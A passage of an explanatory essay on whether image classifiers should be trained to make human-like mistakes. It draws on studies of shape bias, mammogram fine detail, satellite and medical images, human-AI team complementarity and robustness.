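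The networks also need equal accuracy on the test pictures. Otherwise, someone who always predicts that a network will be right will seem better at predicting the more accurate one. The researchers could stop training each network at the same accuracy, or choose the pictures so that every network fails on the same share of them. They should include both ordinary and distorted photographs that neither the networks nor the participants have seen. Several people should check every label, since many answers marked wrong on ImageNet are correct.

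Participants would see each picture without the network's answer and give a probability that the network gets it wrong. They would then name the wrong answer they would expect if it does. The usual score for the probabilities is

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a correct answer, and lower is better. If a network fails on half of the pictures, always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. Someone who says 80% for every failure and 20% for every correct answer gets 0.04.

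People's predictions of a network's labels need a separate score that counts only the network's failures. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of explanations for a bird classifier, counts a prediction as correct if it matches the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. With an accurate model, people can do well on this measure just by recognising the bird. Counting only failures makes the sample smaller, so the test needs many failures. With 400 failures per network and success rates of about 30%, the difference between two networks would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the test would probably detect a real difference of 10 points.

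People who know nothing about the networks can make one set of predictions, which the researchers then score against every network. If the predictions fit the shape-trained networks better, those networks' mistakes are easier to foresee from the picture alone. Other groups should first see a few dozen pictures with one network's answers, then predict that network's answers on new pictures. This would measure how well people can learn a network's tendencies, such as answering "bottle" for noisy pictures. An ordinary network's mistakes might then become as predictable as a shape-trained network's, since it is easy to learn that an ordinary network relies on surface texture.

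To test whether people can explain the mistakes, the researchers would show participants the network's answer after they had made their predictions, and ask them to mark what they think caused it. The researchers would then remove that part or smooth away that texture, and check whether the network's answer changes more often than when they alter something else by the same amount. A person who blames the orange curve for "volcano" would be right only if the network stops answering "volcano" once the curve is gone.

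## What is lost when a classifier is made to err like people

Even if an experiment showed that people can more easily foresee a shape-trained network's mistakes, whether to build one would still depend on what it gives up. Matching people's errors limits accuracy, because the highest possible κ falls once a classifier becomes more accurate than people. A classifier that errs like people could also miss real information that they overlook, and it can't catch a person's mistakes if it repeats them.

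### Surface detail that carries information

Shape is a good guide to everyday objects, since a chair can be almost any colour or material. To see whether other fields differ, Burgert and colleagues repeated their tests on five collections of medical images and five of satellite images. They trained a new ResNet-50 on each collection, then shuffled the test pictures, smoothed away their texture or removed their colour.

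Smoothing lowered accuracy substantially in all five satellite collections, while shuffling lowered it less than it does for everyday photographs. Many of the satellite classes are types of land use, such as fields and residential areas, which have a typical surface but no fixed outline. Removing colour caused a large drop in all the medical collections except a set of chest X-rays, which were already grey. Texture mattered moderately for tissue slides and blood cells but very little for retinas and skin.

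Doctors also rely on colour when they examine skin or tissue, so a network trained to prefer shape could become less like them. This is plausible, but no doctors took these tests. The networks also saw no grey or smoothed pictures during training, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliarity.

#### Mammograms

A study of breast cancer screening included both of these missing pieces. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) blurred mammograms from 720 examinations to different degrees. Ten radiologists and five neural networks judged whether each breast showed cancer. The researchers analysed microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium, separately from soft tissue lesions, which are larger and more diffuse.

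Blur made microcalcifications harder to detect for both radiologists and networks. It had almost no effect on how well radiologists detected soft tissue lesions, but it made the networks worse at detecting them. The networks were therefore using fine detail that the radiologists ignored. Much of this detail lay outside the areas radiologists marked as most suspicious. When the researchers pooled the two kinds of abnormality, the difference between people and networks disappeared, so an overall score for human-likeness would not have shown it.

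The researchers then trained new networks on blurred mammograms. For soft tissue lesions, these networks separated cancer from other cases about as well as the original networks did on sharp ones. Makino and colleagues conclude that the fine detail is "largely dispensable". For microcalcifications, retraining didn't make up for the loss, so the networks needed the fine detail there.

The study doesn't show whether the detail in soft tissue lesions is a valid sign of cancer. Makino and colleagues (2020) called it "spurious" in a preprint of the same paper. The published version rightly drops the word, because doing equally well without a cue doesn't prove that the cue is false. But there is no evidence that the detail adds anything either, and only about 30 malignant soft tissue lesions were available for the comparison. A better test would be whether the detail still predicts cancer at a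 hospital with different equipment and patients. Makino and colleagues mention a cue that failed in an outside evaluation. A skin cancer classifier had learned to associate surgeons' pen marks with melanoma, which raised its rate of false alarms by 40%.

There is better evidence that mammograms contain real signs of cancer that radiologists normally miss. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, showed mammograms to 34 radiologists for half a second each. Some came from women who had no visible lesion yet but developed cancer within three years. Removing the coarsest structure from the images made radiologists about 13 percentage points more likely to rate one of these mammograms as more suspicious than a normal one.

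"Fine detail" here includes all but the coarsest patterns, since the most successful filter removed only those that repeat fewer than about five times from the top of the picture to the bottom. The researchers also brightened the filtered pictures, which may account for some of the gain, and two of the four filters didn't help. The study still shows what could be lost, because these women's mammograms look normal to radiologists in ordinary screening, and a network trained to make the same errors would learn to pass them as normal too.

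### Partners that fail on different pictures

The value of different errors is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a person and a network each get 80 of 100 pictures right, and some procedure chooses between their answers. It can't help when both are wrong, and it isn't needed when both are right. If it picks the right answer on a share q of the remaining pictures, the team gets

right answers = (both right) + q × (exactly one right)

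The table shows the result for q = 0.75.

| Mistakes they share | κ | Both right | Exactly one right | Team's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 72 | 16 | 84 |
| 4 | 0 | 64 | 32 | 88 |

The network is equally accurate in all three rows, but the more its errors resemble the person's, the less it adds.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) tested this on real answers. They added noise to 1,200 ImageNet photographs from the usual 16 categories and collected about 29,000 answers from 145 people, who also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five CNNs classified the same pictures. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each, giving more weight to the answer more likely to be right.

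The model also estimated the correlation between two partners' confidence scores at about 0.7 for two people, 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks, and only about 0.4 for a person and a network. Because of this lower correlation, a person and a network could do better together than two people or two networks, but only if the difference in their accuracy was small. A person paired with AlexNet, the weakest network, didn't always do better than two people.

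Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be "as independent as possible from human judgment", and note that this conflicts with the goal of building models that mimic people. Their results imply that a network whose errors were as human as another person's would help about as much as a second person. Such a network could still be useful because it costs less, but the advantage of pairing a person with a network would be lost.

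#### Newer tests

Later studies support the advantage over groups of people, but an advantage over the machine alone is much rarer. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and a machine judge a case independently and, if they disagree, a second person decides. They applied it to existing data on skin cancer, deepfake videos, forecasts of world events and criminal rearrests. The procedure was more accurate than a majority vote of three people in all six datasets, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28 to 44% fewer human judgements. But the machine alone was more accurate than the procedure in every dataset. The gain over the human vote may therefore come mostly from the machine's higher accuracy, not from its different errors.

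*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the human and the AI alone, and did better in only 30% of cases.

The review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports a Swedish study of breast screening in practice, in which one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. The difference is small, but it shows that the AI could replace the second radiologist without reducing detection. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that, in the same study, two radiologists plus AI did better than the usual two. The radiologists didn't see the AI's results, and any case it flagged went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This arrangement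 makes use of the differences between the AI's errors and the radiologists', since the AI can flag a case that both radiologists passed.

### Noticing the partner's mistakes

Different errors help, however, only if someone can tell which partner is wrong. In the example above, suppose the network with unrelated errors gives such strange answers that, when the two disagree, the person picks the right answer only 60% of the time. The team then gets about 83 pictures right (64 + 0.6 × 32), slightly fewer than with the more human-like network at q = 0.75. If the person can only guess, every team gets 80 right.

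Data from Steyvers and colleagues show how much this judgement matters. On the noisiest pictures, mixed pairs got 75% right when the model used both partners' confidence and corrected for their typical errors, and 64% without this information.

People also don't always make good use of a partner's knowledge. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 643 people who worked with a language model on multiple-choice questions. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave the model's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Making the model more human-like might increase trust, but if two partners use the same cues, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and people who forget this count the shared evidence twice. In Kong and colleagues' mathematical model, someone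 who does this while fully trusting the AI can become less accurate as the AI improves, if the person already has more than half of its cues.

The reply is strongest for mistakes that people can explain but don't share, such as calling the cat with elephant skin an elephant. Shared mistakes are the worst kind for a team of a person and a classifier, because the person has no reason to object. Training a network for high κ therefore works against the benefit claimed in the reply.

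It is also unclear whether people notice explicable mistakes more easily. Someone who sees a cat clearly will reject "oven" at once, even if they can't explain the answer, but might accept "lynx". An explanation may help most when the person is unsure, but a plausible wrong answer is also most persuasive then. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes a finding that people detect and use AI advice more when it complements their own expertise, although they don't always trust it more. This suggests that advice may not need to resemble a person's own thinking to be useful.

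*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) separates how often people are right when the AI is right from how often they are right when it is wrong. Assistance can raise the first rate and lower the second while leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Researchers could settle the matter by measuring both rates with a shape-trained network and with an equally accurate ordinary one. If mistakes people can understand are easier to notice, people should be right more often when the shape-trained network is wrong than when the ordinary one is.

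### Shape bias and general robustness

Advocates of shape could answer that relying on it lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs but improves performance elsewhere. Gavrikov and Keuper tested this on their 48 versions of ResNet-50, using ordinary photographs, corrupted or unusually hard photographs, pictures in other styles (such as sketches and cartoons), and adversarial attacks.

Shape bias did not consistently predict any of the three. Among networks without adversarial training, it correlated only with accuracy on pictures in other styles, and that correlation was moderate. The correlation makes sense, because a sketch of a dog has no fur texture to use. On one set of hard natural photographs, only networks with a strong texture bias improved notably.

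Adversarially trained networks, by contrast, did best on attacks and on pictures in other styles when their shape bias was around 0.5, and did worse above or below that. The networks that resisted attacks best were all adversarially trained, so the training may explain their success better than the balance of shape and texture does.

Relying on coarse structure didn't help much either. Networks that kept more of their accuracy on blurred pictures resisted attacks better, but had no consistent advantage on the other tests. Networks with some ability to use high frequencies, which carry fine detail, did better on everything except attacks. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that this could reflect shortcuts common to the test sets, which would make fine detail look more useful than it is.

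These results are evidence against training for shape bias, but weaker evidence against relying on shape, because a network can get a high shape-bias score by being bad at texture. When Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50s, adversarial training raised that score more than methods that teach shape directly. Scores on the visual anagrams predicted resistance to noise better than shape bias did, but that comparison mixed many architectures. Repeating it on networks of one design would show whether the ability to use global shape is a better guide than shape bias.

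Gavrikov and Keuper also accept that there may be other reasons to make networks more like people, such as interpretability. In that case, the question is whether the benefit outweighs the lost accuracy.

### When a familiar mistake is worth some accuracy

The loss in accuracy varies widely. A ResNet-50 lost 16 percentage points when it was trained only on repainted photographs, while OpenCLIP lost 6, on a different test, when its pictures were blurred.

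Giving up a few points of accuracy for humanlike mistakes makes most sense when people have to decide in advance how far to rely on a system. A driver can't check each answer from a car's vision system, but can slow down or take over in fog if that is where it tends to fail. The driver can't prepare in the same way for failures in clear weather on objects that anyone would recognise. Humanlike mistakes may also be worth some lost accuracy in a program that sorts family photographs, where errors do little harm and mistaking a wolf for a dog annoys people less than mistaking an oven for one. In both cases the mistakes need to be predictable, and for the car they also need to be rare.

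Making a classifier err like people is a bad trade when its job is to find what people miss. A classifier used as a second reader of mammograms should flag cancers that the first reader missed, and a deepfake detector is most useful if it picks up traces that viewers can't see. The trade also makes little sense for land-use maps made from thousands of satellite images, because nobody checks each answer and a mistake does the same harm whether or not a person could explain it.

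Some uses may not require a choice. Blurring the input changes OpenCLIP's behaviour without retraining, so a system could classify both the sharp picture and a blurred copy. It would report the answer for the sharp picture and warn the user if the two answers differed, since the reported answer might then depend on detail that people don't use. The warning would also appear when that detail is valid, as it is for microcalcifications, so the user would still have to check the picture. Researchers could easily test whether people catch more mistakes this way, using the same two measures: how often people are right when the system is right, and how often they are right when it is wrong.
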